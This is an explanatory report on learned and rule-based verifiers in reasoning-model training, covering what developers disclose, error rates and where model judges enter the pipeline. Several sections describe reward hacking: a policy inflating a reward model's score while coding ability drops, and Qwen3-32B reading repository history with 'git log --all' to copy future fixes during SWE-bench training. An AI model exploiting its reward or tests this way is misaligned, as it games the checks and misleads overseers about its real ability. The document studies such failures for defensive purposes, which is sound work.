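# What frontier model technical reports disclose about learned verifiers in reasoning-model training

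## What is a learned verifier, and where can it enter the training of a reasoning model?

A learned verifier is a neural network that decides whether a response to a problem is correct. Developers use learned verifiers to train reasoning models, which are large language models that write out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before answering. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks each attempt right or wrong, and an algorithm makes the attempts marked right more likely. The method suits mathematics, programming and science questions with definite answers, because a checker can mark those without a human.

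The usual name for this is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to an open training recipe called Tülu 3 and credits DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with popularizing the approach. The survey describes a program replacing the neural reward model that developers had previously trained on human preferences. In practice, however, the checker is often a language model too, and for models built inside companies, the main evidence about it is what the developers have published.

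### The reward, and what the algorithm does with it

The notation here comes from *Kimi k1.5* (2025), Moonshot AI's technical report on training its reasoning model. Each question x has a stored reference answer y*. The model writes a chain of thought and then an answer y. The reward r(x, y, y*) is 1 if the checker judges that y is correct given y*, and 0 otherwise. The goal of training is to maximize the average reward over all questions. The reward function does not include the chain of thought, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

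Many developers turn these rewards into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the algorithm samples a group of G responses, collects their rewards r_1 to r_G, and gives response i an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report, describes sampling 16 responses per question. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the verifier mistakenly rejects one of the four, that response's advantage drops to about −0.48, and the update pushes the model away from a correct answer. If all 16 receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The formula doesn't account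 for uncertainty about the verifier's judgments, and Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes.

### Kinds of checker

If a question's reference answer is stored as 2^19 and a response ends in 524288, the response is correct and should earn a reward of 1, because the two numbers are equal.

A rule-based checker is a fixed program that decides whether a response is correct. For code, it runs the response against unit tests. For mathematics, it compares the response's answer with a reference answer, and the simplest version does this character by character. That version rejects "2^19" when the reference answer is "524288", although the two are equal. Rejecting a correct response like this is called a false negative. A false positive is accepting a wrong response, such as "524289".

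Developers therefore add more steps to the program. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) describes a typical sequence. The program extracts the last boxed expression in the response, then normalises it and the reference by stripping units and currency signs and rewriting fractions and roots in a standard form. If both parse as real numbers, it compares them within a tolerance of 10^-6. As a last resort, it converts both to symbolic form and accepts the response if their difference simplifies to zero. This step would match 2^19 with 524288 but not with 524289, where the difference is −1.

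These steps have faults too. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four rule-based mathematics checkers on mathematically equivalent rewrites of reference answers, and the checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of them. For one checker, 93% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Another produced false positives, even without a neural network, because it allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. When the reference was 10,000 or more, it accepted every off-by-one answer on which it returned a verdict, so it would accept 524289 if the reference were 524288.

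How a checker extracts the answer from a response can matter as much as how it compares that answer with the correct one. When the AI company Hugging Face replaced the answer checker behind its public ranking of open models and re-scored all 3,751 entries, the scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) explains that those models usually put their answers in a box, and the old checker could not extract boxed answers.

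Other failures are harder to repair with more rules. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the examples of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", and of 0.5π and 90°, which match only if the question is about angles. They tested three widely used checkers on the output of a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but on average the checkers rejected about 14% of the right answers. These wrong rejections are the main reason to use a language model.

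A reference-matching verifier is a learned verifier that receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and judges whether the two answers agree. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) distinguishes models fine-tuned for this comparison from general-purpose models prompted to make it. The 2^19 example comes from *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a technical report by ByteDance's Seed group. The group's Seed-Verifier is a language model that applies a set of principles written by people. It returns YES if the two answers are essentially equivalent and NO otherwise. The group found that it sometimes returned YES and sometimes NO on pairs such as 2^19 and 524288. A string matcher makes the same error every time, whereas a verifier like this one could give opposite rewards to two identical responses in the same group of 16.

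A language model can also accept wrong answers that a rule-based checker would reject. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares the two kinds of verifier on one model's answers to 500 mathematics problems. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers, including a decimal where the reference answer was a fraction, and wrongly accepted none. The language model wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. This is only one language-model verifier on one set of answers, and others do much better, but replacing rules with a model does not necessarily reduce false negatives and can add false positives.

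A chain-of-thought verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. On the running example, it might work out that 2^10 is 1024 and 2^9 is 512, multiply them to get 524288, and then accept the answer. ByteDance trained one, the Seed-Thinking-Verifier, by treating verification as another checkable task and optimising it alongside ordinary mathematics problems. ByteDance reports that it gives consistent verdicts on pairs like the one in the example, but uses considerable compute. The Kimi Team also trained a chain-of-thought verifier, and both teams measured higher accuracy than with a verifier that did not reason first.

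A scalar reward model outputs a single score with no written reasoning. For 524288, it might output a score of 0.9. The Kimi Team's "Classic RM" is a scalar reward model made from a language model with an added output layer that produces the score, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples. It also receives the reference answer, so it is a reference-matching verifier too. The labels overlap because some describe a verifier's input and others describe its output. A generative reward model instead writes its score or verdict as text, with or without reasoning. Commercial fine-tuning services use the term "model grader" for a language model prompted to score responses during training.

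All of these can check an answer against y* only if a short y* exists. A request to prove that 2^19 − 1 is prime has no short y*, because the correct response is an argument. A program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. For a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, the learned option is a proof verifier, a model that grades the whole argument. The DeepSeek and Kimi teams both left proof questions out of their reinforcement learning data. DeepSeek said this was because the correctness of a proof is hard to determine.

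### Where a learned model can enter the pipeline

The obvious place to use a learned verifier is in computing the reward, r(x, y, y*), for every sampled response during reinforcement learning. The Kimi Team trained a reward model to do this for questions with free-form answers and used test cases for code. ByteDance's group used a model-based verifier for its science and mathematics questions. DeepSeek's team did not use neural reward models to compute rewards for reasoning tasks, citing reward hacking, in which a model gains reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task.

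A verifier can also select training data. In rejection sampling, a developer samples many responses, keeps those that a checker accepts, and uses them as examples for supervised training. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the selection rule as an indicator that equals 1 when y = y* and 0 otherwise. A language model can evaluate this indicator. DeepSeek's team collected about 600,000 reasoning examples through rejection sampling. For some of these, DeepSeek-V3, an earlier general-purpose model, compared the response with the reference answer, wrote an analysis, and then labelled the response correct or incorrect. ByteDance used Seed-Verifier for the same purpose, and the Kimi Team used rules and reward models together.

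Verifier errors have different effects in data filtering than in the reward. A false positive adds a wrong solution to the training set, while a false negative only discards a correct one. In the basic form of the method, a fixed model generates the samples once, so it gets no ongoing feedback from the verifier and cannot learn the verifier's weaknesses.

Before any of this, developers have to decide which questions to train on and whether the stored answers are right. ByteDance's group had strong reasoning models answer each question several times. It suspected that the reference answer was wrong if the models agreed with each other but not with the reference, or if they disagreed with the reference after very little reasoning. Human experts then checked the flagged questions. In the running example, the question would be flagged if a typing error had left 2^18 as the reference and the models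 kept answering 524288. To filter out questions that were too easy to guess, the Kimi Team prompted a model to answer each one without any chain of thought, and removed the question if any of eight attempts matched the reference answer. In both cases a neural network helps decide which pairs of x and y* are used in training, whatever later computes the reward.

A language model can write the tests used to check code. Many contest problems on the web come without test cases, so the Kimi Team had its own base model write programs to generate them. The team produced 50 test cases for each problem and ran 10 known-correct submissions on each test case. A test case counted as valid if at least 7 of the 10 submissions gave matching results, and the problem entered the training set if at least 9 of the 10 passed all the valid tests. Of 1,000 contest problems, 323 met these criteria. DeepSeek's team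 used an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, in a similar way for several thousand competition problems. It used correct submissions to discard invalid tests, then kept the tests that caught faulty submissions. The team describes this work as part of preparing for the fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. A program can run such tests without a neural network, but a neural network helped determine what they check.

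A "verifiable reward" can still involve a neural network, and developers differ on what "verifiable" means. *Kimi k1.5* uses the word for problems that predefined rules can score, and puts free-form answers in a separate class that needs a reward model. *Seed1.5-Thinking* uses it for any problem with a definitive answer, and a language model may do the verifying. A developer can also truthfully report that rules supplied every reasoning reward during reinforcement learning but still have used a language model to choose the supervised data, as DeepSeek did. Any claim that a developer "used" or "avoided" learned verifiers therefore needs to specify the step.

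### Technical reports and system cards

How much a developer discloses about these steps depends partly on the kind of document it publishes. A technical report is a developer's own account of how it built a model. In its abstract, the Kimi Team says it will describe its training techniques, data recipes and infrastructure, and DeepSeek's team includes an example of the prompt it gave DeepSeek-V3 to judge answers. Readers can often learn from such a report what the verifier received, what it returned and where in the pipeline it was used.

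A system card is a developer's own account of a model's abilities and safety tests. *AI System Disclosures*, a page from the US government agency NTIA, describes system cards as disclosures about entire AI systems. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview is representative. It covers capabilities, cybersecurity, alignment, the model's welfare and users' experiences, and its table of contents allots about one page to training data and process. A long card doesn't necessarily reveal much about training. The DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* lists training data and methods as undisclosed for two later Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, although their system card was long.

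The cards also vary. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of documentation from five leading developers, found major differences in scope and emphasis. For example, Google's document for Gemini 3 had detailed sections on training data and architecture, while OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations. A card need not describe the reward, so one that never mentions graders is weak evidence that the developer used none.

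## Which reports kept neural reward models out of reasoning training, and on what evidence?

DeepSeek's refusal to use neural reward models, announced with the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, is the best known. DeepSeek trained the first of the release's two reasoning models, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had so far learned only to predict text. For R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand worked examples (the "cold start"), ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, fine-tuned the base model again on about 800,000 examples, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that mixed reasoning problems with general requests. Rules supplied the rewards for reasoning problems in every round of reinforcement learning. However, DeepSeek did use learned judges elsewhere, and its published evidence supports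 a narrower claim than its refusal suggests.

### The reward and the case against a neural one

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the reward for R1-Zero had two parts, accuracy and format. On math problems, the model had to put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box, so that a program could check it. On programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. The format reward went to responses that put their reasoning between opening and closing tags. For R1, DeepSeek added a third term, the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language, because the model often mixed languages. This slightly lowered benchmark scores, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the output easier to read.

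DeepSeek left out neural reward models because they "may suffer from reward hacking in the large-scale reinforcement learning process", and because retraining them takes extra computing resources and complicates the pipeline. The two reasons are connected. As training changes the reasoning model, its responses drift away from the ones the reward model learned from, and the reward model can become inaccurate. The developer then has to collect new examples and retrain it, perhaps several times, whereas an answer matcher or a set of unit tests needs no retraining.

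*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's handbook on reinforcement learning, argues in general terms that a learned reward model is an approximation whose errors the model in training can exploit. GRPO can strongly reinforce such an error. Suppose all 16 responses to a hard question are wrong. A checker that rejects all of them produces no update. If a learned verifier accepts one by mistake, that response gets an advantage of about +3.87, the largest possible in a group of 16, and the other fifteen get about −0.26 each. Whatever set the accepted response apart, such as a confident closing phrase, becomes more likely next time. False negatives are less dangerous in this respect. A string matcher that rejects 2^19 when the reference is 524288 trains the model to write its numbers out in full, which is a nuisance but doesn't let the model score without solving the problem.

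### Data that rules can check

Reasoning training without a neural reward model is only practical if rules can grade the answers. Most of the public detail about the problems DeepSeek used comes from the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the paper that *Nature* published later in 2025. The supplement lists four kinds of reasoning data for reinforcement learning.

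| Kind | Prompts | Content | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Exam and competition questions | A number, expression or equation that matches the reference answer |
| Code | 17,000 | Contest problems and bug fixes | Code that passes the tests |
| STEM | 22,000 | Science questions with four to eight options | The correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Brain teasers, logic puzzles and synthetic problems | The correct option or number |

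The count for code is uncertain. DeepSeek's table lists 17,000 contest problems and bug fixes combined, but its text describes 17,000 contest problems and another 8,000 bug fixes from real GitHub issues. The overall total is either 80,000 or 88,000.

DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, as the previous section mentioned. The science questions don't need a learned verifier because they are multiple choice, so the program only has to compare a letter. Nearly half of them are chemistry, where free-form answers could name the same compound in several ways or describe the same mechanism in different words.

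The drawback of multiple-choice questions is that the model can guess. If it picks at random among four options, about 4 of 16 responses will be right, and each of those gets the advantage of +1.73 from the earlier example, whatever its chain of thought contained. So the checker can grade multiple-choice answers almost perfectly, but a correct answer is weaker evidence of good reasoning. Xiaomi's researchers judged this trade-off differently and removed multiple-choice problems from their mathematics data.

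R1-Zero shows that rules were enough to train a strong reasoner on data like this. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% according to the January paper; the *Nature* version gives the final accuracy as 77.9%. This does not show that a learned verifier would have done worse. Showing that would require a second run on the same problems with a learned verifier in place of the rules.

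*Reasoning over mathematical objects* compares the performance of models trained with rewards from rule-based and model-based verifiers. A strong model-based verifier was highly important when the answers were harder to verify. The choice of verifier seems to have mattered much less on DeepScaleR, a training set with many numerical answers from mathematics competitions. DeepSeek's mathematics problems look closer to those in DeepScaleR, so DeepSeek probably lost little accuracy by relying on rules. That would be a sensible reason to use rules even if neural verifiers were impossible to hack.

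### The hacking DeepSeek documented

The *Nature* supplement has a short section on reward hacking, where a model earns higher scores from its reward model without getting better at the task. The section's one figure shows the reward rising over about 700 training steps while the model's pass rate on problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls. The pass-rate axis runs from 0.28 to 0.36, so the decline is probably a few percentage points.

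The reward in the figure, however, came from DeepSeek's "helpful reward model", which was used for general requests such as creative writing, editing and role-play. DeepSeek trained it on ranked responses to about 66,000 questions. Under the prompt that DeepSeek published for comparing responses, a judge receives no reference answer. It first writes its own answer, then compares two assistants' answers for helpfulness, relevance, concision and, where appropriate, creativity. It chooses one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better".

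A reference-matching verifier has a much narrower task. It checks whether, for example, 2^19 and 524288 are the same number, and a response cannot earn credit for being pleasant to read unless the verifier makes a mistake. If the verifier were being hacked, it would accept more and more answers while the share that really matched the reference stayed flat or fell. DeepSeek's figure instead compares a helpfulness score with programming ability, which could diverge even if the reward model measured helpfulness perfectly. The figure is good evidence against rewarding reasoning with a general preference model, but weak evidence against using a model that checks answers against a reference.

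DeepSeek responded to the reward hacking it had found by using preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last round of reinforcement learning, according to the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. This leaves the reward model as hackable as before but gives the reasoning model less time to learn how to hack it.

Research outside DeepSeek provides better evidence for the broader concern. Huang and colleagues found that model-based verifiers raised the share of correct answers accepted from 84% to 92% on Skywork-OR1, a widely used mathematics dataset. When they used such verifiers in reinforcement learning, higher accuracy in static tests did not always improve training, and some runs suffered from reward hacking. They also found that fine-tuning a verifier for accuracy introduced new weaknesses. These verifiers compared answers with references, so DeepSeek's concern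 holds for at least some models of that type.

DeepSeek itself is more favourable to neural reward models in the *Nature* supplement. It describes two approaches as robust ways to mitigate reward hacking: rule-based rewards, and a language model that assesses an answer against a predefined ground truth. The team found the second particularly effective when the answer is a phrase or a single sentence, and less effective for open-ended generation and long-form writing. The supplement refers to the team's "investigations" but gives no error rates or training curves for this finding.

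Whether this is consistent with the refusal depends on what DeepSeek means by a "neural reward model". If the term covers any neural network that produces a reward, the two statements are hard to reconcile. If it means a trained model that scores responses without a reference, they are compatible, and DeepSeek has never argued against verifiers that match answers to a reference. The second reading fits the evidence better, but DeepSeek's terminology doesn't settle the question, because it also uses "generative reward model" for a language model that compares an answer with a reference.

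### Process reward models

DeepSeek has a separate argument against process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a solution instead of only its final answer and so could penalise a lucky guess. It lists three limitations in a passage on unsuccessful attempts. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether a given step is correct, since automatic labelling may be unreliable and human labelling does not scale. Third, DeepSeek writes that using such a model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and repeats its point about the resources needed for retraining.

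DeepSeek-R1's main reason for leaving out neural reward models is that they "may" suffer from reward hacking. It makes a stronger claim about process reward models, that using one "inevitably" leads to reward hacking, and cites Gao and colleagues (2022) in support. In its own experiments, DeepSeek found only that the benefits of a process reward model were limited compared with the computation it added to large-scale training. The team still considers these models good at reranking finished responses or guiding a search, and it cautions that its failures do not show that the approach cannot work.

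None of this evidence applies directly to reference-matching verifiers. A process reward model has no stored answer for each step, so it must assess whether the reasoning is sound, which is much harder than comparing two final answers.

### The January version and the later one

The passage on process reward models is almost identical in the two versions of the paper. The January version also gives the two reasons for rejecting neural reward models, applying them specifically to R1-Zero, and describes the use of DeepSeek-V3 as a judge in one sentence. Much of the other evidence appears only in the later version, including the table of training data, the judge's prompt, the reward-hacking figure and the favourable remarks about language models with a ground truth.

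Peer review explains at least part of the difference. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek clarified technical details, including the kinds of data it had used, in response to reviewers' comments. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, and reviewer Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face called this "a very welcome precedent".

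The January R1 paper stated without qualification that neural reward models get hacked, and developers who built on it had no way to see which reward model DeepSeek meant. Mistral and Xiaomi both published their recipes within five months of that paper.

### Where learned models entered anyway

The largest role for a learned verifier in R1 came between the two rounds of reinforcement learning, when DeepSeek-V3 judged answers in rejection sampling. Until then, the team had used only problems that rules could check; with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, it could add others.

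In the example prompt in the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek-V3 acts as an evaluation assistant and receives the question, the reference answer and the answer to evaluate. It must judge the answer "correct" if it fully agrees with the reference in both reasoning and conclusion, without errors or omissions, and "incorrect" if it contains major errors in key steps or in the conclusion, or misses the point of the question. Because the model gives its analysis before its verdict, it is a chain-of-thought verifier, but DeepSeek prompted it rather than training it for this purpose.

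The two definitions don't cover a response that reaches the right final answer with a minor slip in its working. Such a response has an error, but not a major one, so the judge has to choose which definition to apply. The prompt also requires agreement in reasoning as well as in the final answer, and the judge can check the reasoning against the reference only if the reference includes a worked solution. When the reference is just an answer, such as 524288, the judge has to assess the mathematics itself.

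DeepSeek gives no error rate for the judge where it introduces the prompt. The nearest published measure comes from RewardBench, which tests whether a model, given no reference, prefers the better of two responses. DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.3% on its reasoning questions, and 89.2% when DeepSeek took a majority vote over six judgments. In rejection sampling, the judge instead compares one response with a reference, so its accuracy there could be well above or below these figures.

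It is also unclear how many of the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples the judge handled. The supplement lists 395,285 examples for mathematics, 211,129 for code, 10,124 for STEM and 10,395 for logic. It describes the mathematics questions as verifiable either by deterministic rules or against specific answers, but does not give the number in each group. If the judge mainly covered free-form mathematics, it could have influenced anything from a small fraction to a large part of the set.

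DeepSeek also used the same 800,000 reasoning and general examples to fine-tune six smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, without any reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen version scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by large-scale reinforcement learning instead. Most of that gap probably reflects R1's strength as a teacher. Still, the six models, which many people ran on their own computers as "DeepSeek-R1", learned to reason entirely from filtered examples, and a language model filtered some of those examples.

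Using DeepSeek-V3 as a judge for rejection sampling is consistent with the concern about reward hacking, because the samples come from a fixed checkpoint that cannot adapt to the judge.

DeepSeek-V2.5, an older model, helped build the tests for the cold-start code data. The team had collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, a similar Japanese site, but neither site publishes its test cases. The team therefore prompted DeepSeek-V2.5 to write Python programs that generate adversarial inputs, large enough that inefficient code would exceed the time limit. In the worked example, which concerns counting certain substrings, the programs generate long random strings, a string of one repeated character and a string of two alternating characters. Because the team then filtered the tests against real submissions, a bad generator would mostly have wasted effort or left some cases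 untested.

### DeepSeek's earlier practice

DeepSeek used both rule-based and model-based rewards in the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, but declined to use the model-based kind for R1 a month later. For V3, rules checked responses to mathematics problems with a boxed answer and programming problems with test cases. For questions with free-form reference answers, a reward model checked whether the response matched the reference. For questions with no definite answer, such as creative writing, the reward model scored the response given only the question.

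DeepSeek built this reward model from fine-tuned checkpoints of DeepSeek-V3. The training data included both each reward and the chain of thought leading to it, which DeepSeek thought would help reduce reward hacking in specific tasks. DeepSeek already regarded rules as more reliable because they are hard to manipulate, and used them wherever it could.

Between December and January, DeepSeek changed which problems it used in reinforcement learning, though its opinion of rule-based rewards hardly changed. For DeepSeek-V3, it included free-form questions and needed a model to grade them. For R1, it held those questions back until rejection sampling, where a model graded them once, outside the training loop. Moonshot AI instead kept free-form answers in reinforcement learning for Kimi k1.5 and trained a verifier to grade them.

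### Magistral and MiMo

Two other companies published rules-only recipes in the months after R1. Both took R1 as a reference point, but their stated reasons for using only rules differ from DeepSeek's.

*Magistral* (2025) describes the first reasoning model from the French company Mistral. Mistral limited training to problems with verifiable solutions, meaning mathematics with a numerical answer or an expression, and code with tests. It filtered out proofs and multi-part problems because their correctness is difficult to verify. This reason concerns the data and would apply whether or not neural reward models were easy to hack.

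A response that breaks Mistral's formatting rules gets a reward of 0. One that follows them gets 0.1, and a correct answer adds 0.9. The mathematics checker is the usual rule-based kind and uses several parsers and the symbolic algebra program SymPy. The code checker runs 20 randomly chosen tests, the same 20 for every response in a group, with a four-second limit for each. Overlong responses lose up to 0.1.

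Mistral's reward includes one learned component, a small text classifier called fastText. Mistral ran it on the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, and added 0.1 if all three were in the same language. A model could in principle exploit this classifier, but it would gain at most 0.1 out of a possible 1.1, and the classifier doesn't affect whether the answer is graded as correct.

Mistral's data filtering relied much more on models. It began with 699,000 mathematics problems and had 501,000 after checking their format. It had its general-purpose model, Mistral Large 2, attempt each problem 16 times, and removed those that the model never solved or solved too often. It then trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the remaining problems. Because the first pass had probably removed some hard but solvable problems, Mistral used this stronger model to filter the original dataset again,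 which left 38,000 problems.

At this stage Mistral also dropped problems where most of the stronger model's attempts agreed on an answer that differed from the reference. ByteDance sent such cases to human experts. Dropping them takes less work than expert review, but it also removes correct problems on which the model tends to make the same mistake. For code, when existing solutions agreed on an output but none passed the test, Mistral assumed the test was wrong and replaced the expected output with the most common one.

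Mistral raised Medium 3's score on AIME 2024 from 26.8% to 73.6% using reinforcement learning alone, with no examples from an existing reasoning model. This result independently supports DeepSeek's approach.

Xiaomi's *MiMo* (2025) is stricter, using only rule-based accuracy rewards with no extra terms for format or length. The Math-Verify library marked 100,000 mathematics problems, and unit tests marked 30,000 programming problems. Xiaomi cites reward hacking to explain its choice of problems rather than its choice of reward. To reduce the risk, it had a language model filter out proof-based and multiple-choice questions. Unlike some other developers, it also declined to rewrite problems so that their answers became integers.

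Xiaomi's concern differs from DeepSeek's because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer without exploiting a neural network. An integer may also be easier to guess than the expression it replaced. In Xiaomi's view, even a flawless checker can reward bad reasoning if the question is easy to answer by chance. DeepSeek's 22,000 multiple-choice science questions would presumably have failed Xiaomi's filter. Mistral instead rewrote multiple-choice questions without the answer options, expecting this to make verification more robust and the problems harder.

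The companies also disagree about partial credit for code. According to Xiaomi, DeepSeek rewarded a solution only if it passed every test. On very hard problems, no response then gets a reward, so the model learns nothing. Xiaomi had several models attempt each problem, measured how often their solutions passed each test, and grouped the tests by difficulty. Under its "strict" scheme, a solution gets a group's points only if it passes every test in that group and every easier group. Under its "soft" scheme, each group's points are divided equally among its tests. Language models thus helped set the value of each test, but code execution still decided whether a solution passed.

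Mistral tried a simpler version, with a reward proportional to the share of tests passed. Training was faster and discarded only a third as much data, but the final score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, was 2% lower. Mistral suspected that partial rewards could give a false signal to incorrect solutions. For example, a wrong program that passes 18 of 20 tests would earn 90% of the reward. A checker with no neural network can therefore still encourage wrong answers if it gives partial credit.

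Rule-based rewards also save less computing than the usual argument for them implies. *What Broke & Why* says that scoring with a program takes almost no resources because the developer has no second model to run. But Xiaomi had to evaluate thousands of problems in each iteration, some with hundreds of test cases, and found that this left expensive GPUs idle. It set up dedicated servers for the code tests and computed rewards while the model was still generating other responses. DeepSeek did much the same, because its rule-based checks needed no GPU memory but took a long time to run. Rules do save computing in mathematics, where matching answers is fast.

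### The rules-first position in 2026

Developers still prefer rules for problems that rules can check, but experience since R1 has made it harder to treat those rules as safe. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an example involving SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model has to fix real bugs in software projects and unit tests decide whether the fix works. The packaged copies of some projects still contained their later history, including the human programmers' fixes. In a reinforcement learning experiment, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B tended to look up those future changes. Xiaomi tracked the behaviour by counting commands such as "git log --all", which lists a project's full history.

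The tests correctly accepted copied fixes, because the copied code worked, but the reward failed because the model could pass the tests without finding the bug. A learned verifier given only the finished code would have rewarded the copied fixes too. Xiaomi switched to corrected copies for evaluation, applied the benchmark's official remedy to its own training data, and reports that repeated checks found no such hacking in MiMo-V2-Flash.

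*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still holds that simple rule-based verifiers or test cases are usually effective for tasks that are easy to verify. But for tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek has replaced scalar reward models with a generative reward model, which judges responses using rubrics (written marking criteria). The model being trained also acts as the judge, and DeepSeek applies reinforcement learning to both its answers and its judging.

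This arrangement partly answers DeepSeek's second objection of January 2025, the resources needed to retrain a separate reward model, because the judge now improves during the main training run. It is less clear whether it answers the first. A fixed exploit should be harder to sustain against a judge that keeps learning, but a model that grades its own answers may also miss the kinds of errors it makes.

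## Which reports trained a verifier to reason before judging, and how much more accurate was it?

Moonshot AI, ByteDance and Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops language models, each trained a verifier to reason before giving its verdict and published its accuracy alongside that of a verifier that does not reason first. All three verifiers compare a response with a reference answer. Moonshot AI published its figures in January 2025, ByteDance in April, and Meituan in September, in *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking*, its technical report on a reasoning model with 560 billion parameters.

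| Developer and model | Rule-based checker | Verifier without reasoning | Verifier with reasoning | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI, Kimi k1.5 | Not given | 84.4% | 98.5% | Manual spot checks, number not given |
| ByteDance, Seed1.5-Thinking | Not given | 82.7% | 99.3% | 456 human-labelled cases that the verifier without reasoning handled inconsistently |
| Meituan, LongCat-Flash-Thinking | 80.9% | 94.0% | 98.8% | Human-labelled set, size not given |

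In each row, the verifier that reasons has a lower error rate, by a factor of about 10 for Moonshot AI, 26 for ByteDance and 5 for Meituan. The rows are not comparable with one another, because each developer chose its own test cases and ByteDance deliberately chose difficult ones.

### Kimi k1.5's two reward models

*Kimi k1.5* describes two reward models that the Kimi Team built to recognise equivalent answers, such as a² − 4 and (a + 2)(a − 2). The team fine-tuned each model on about 800,000 examples.

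The Classic RM's added output layer, or "value head", produces only a score. The chain-of-thought version can write out its reasoning before it decides, for example by expanding (a + 2)(a − 2) to a² + 2a − 2a − 4. The Kimi Team fine-tuned it on examples that included reasoning, and it gives its final judgement in JSON, a format that a program can read. The team used this version in reinforcement learning because its feedback was more often correct.

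In manual spot checks, the Classic RM was correct about 84.4% of the time and the chain-of-thought version 98.5%. If those rates held during training, the Classic RM would give an average of 2.5 wrong rewards per group of 16 responses, and the chain-of-thought version would give 0.24.

The team doesn't say how many responses it checked, so the margin of error on the 98.5% figure is unclear. One error in 66 responses would give that accuracy, and the true error rate could then plausibly be as high as 8%. Fifteen errors in 1,000 would give the same accuracy, but the true error rate would probably be below 2.5%. Even 8% would be about half the error rate measured for the Classic RM, so the team's choice looks sound either way.

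It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the reasoning itself, because worked judgements also give a model more to learn from in training than bare labels do. A fairer test would train a model on the worked judgements and then make it judge without reasoning first.

### Errors that a better verifier cannot fix

A verifier that only compares answers, however accurate, will reward a right answer reached through bad reasoning. The Kimi Team calls this a false positive, although the verifier has judged the answer correctly. To reduce these false positives, the team removed multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions from its reinforcement learning prompts.

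For general question-answering, it also used the test described earlier, in which a model guesses the answer up to eight times without reasoning. If each guess has a 25% chance of being right, as with four equally likely options, the test removes the question about 90% of the time. At 5% per guess, it removes the question about a third of the time, and at 1%, about 8% of the time. The test therefore removes most questions that are easy to guess but leaves many that a model would sometimes guess correctly over thousands of attempts.

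The Kimi Team's filter protects training from lucky guesses, but it probably also makes answers harder to verify, which increases the need for an accurate verifier. Answers that are easy to guess, such as single digits and option letters, are also easy for a program to check. The remaining questions are more likely to have long expressions as answers, which a model can write in many equivalent ways.

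ByteDance dealt with the same problem by rewriting questions. It turned multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank or short-answer ones, which left no options to guess from. It also changed some mathematics problems to have integer answers, which are easier to check but, as Xiaomi's researchers feared, may also be easier to guess.

### Seed-Verifier and Seed-Thinking-Verifier

ByteDance describes its two verifiers as "progressive" solutions to the same problem. Seed-Verifier returns YES or NO directly, while Seed-Thinking-Verifier reasons first. ByteDance trained the thinking version alongside its mathematics tasks, presumably using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. This method requires many cases with known verdicts, and ByteDance doesn't explain where it got them.

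*Seed1.5-Thinking* includes one worked case. The question is about sequences of 0s, 1s and 2s in which no three consecutive terms include all three digits. It asks for an explicit formula for f(n), the number of such sequences of length n, and for the limit of f(n)/3^n. The reference answer to the first part is a recurrence, a rule that calculates each value from earlier ones:

f(1) = 3, f(2) = 9, f(n) = 2f(n − 1) + f(n − 2)

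The response gives a direct formula instead:

f(n) = (3/2)((1 + √2)^n + (1 − √2)^n)

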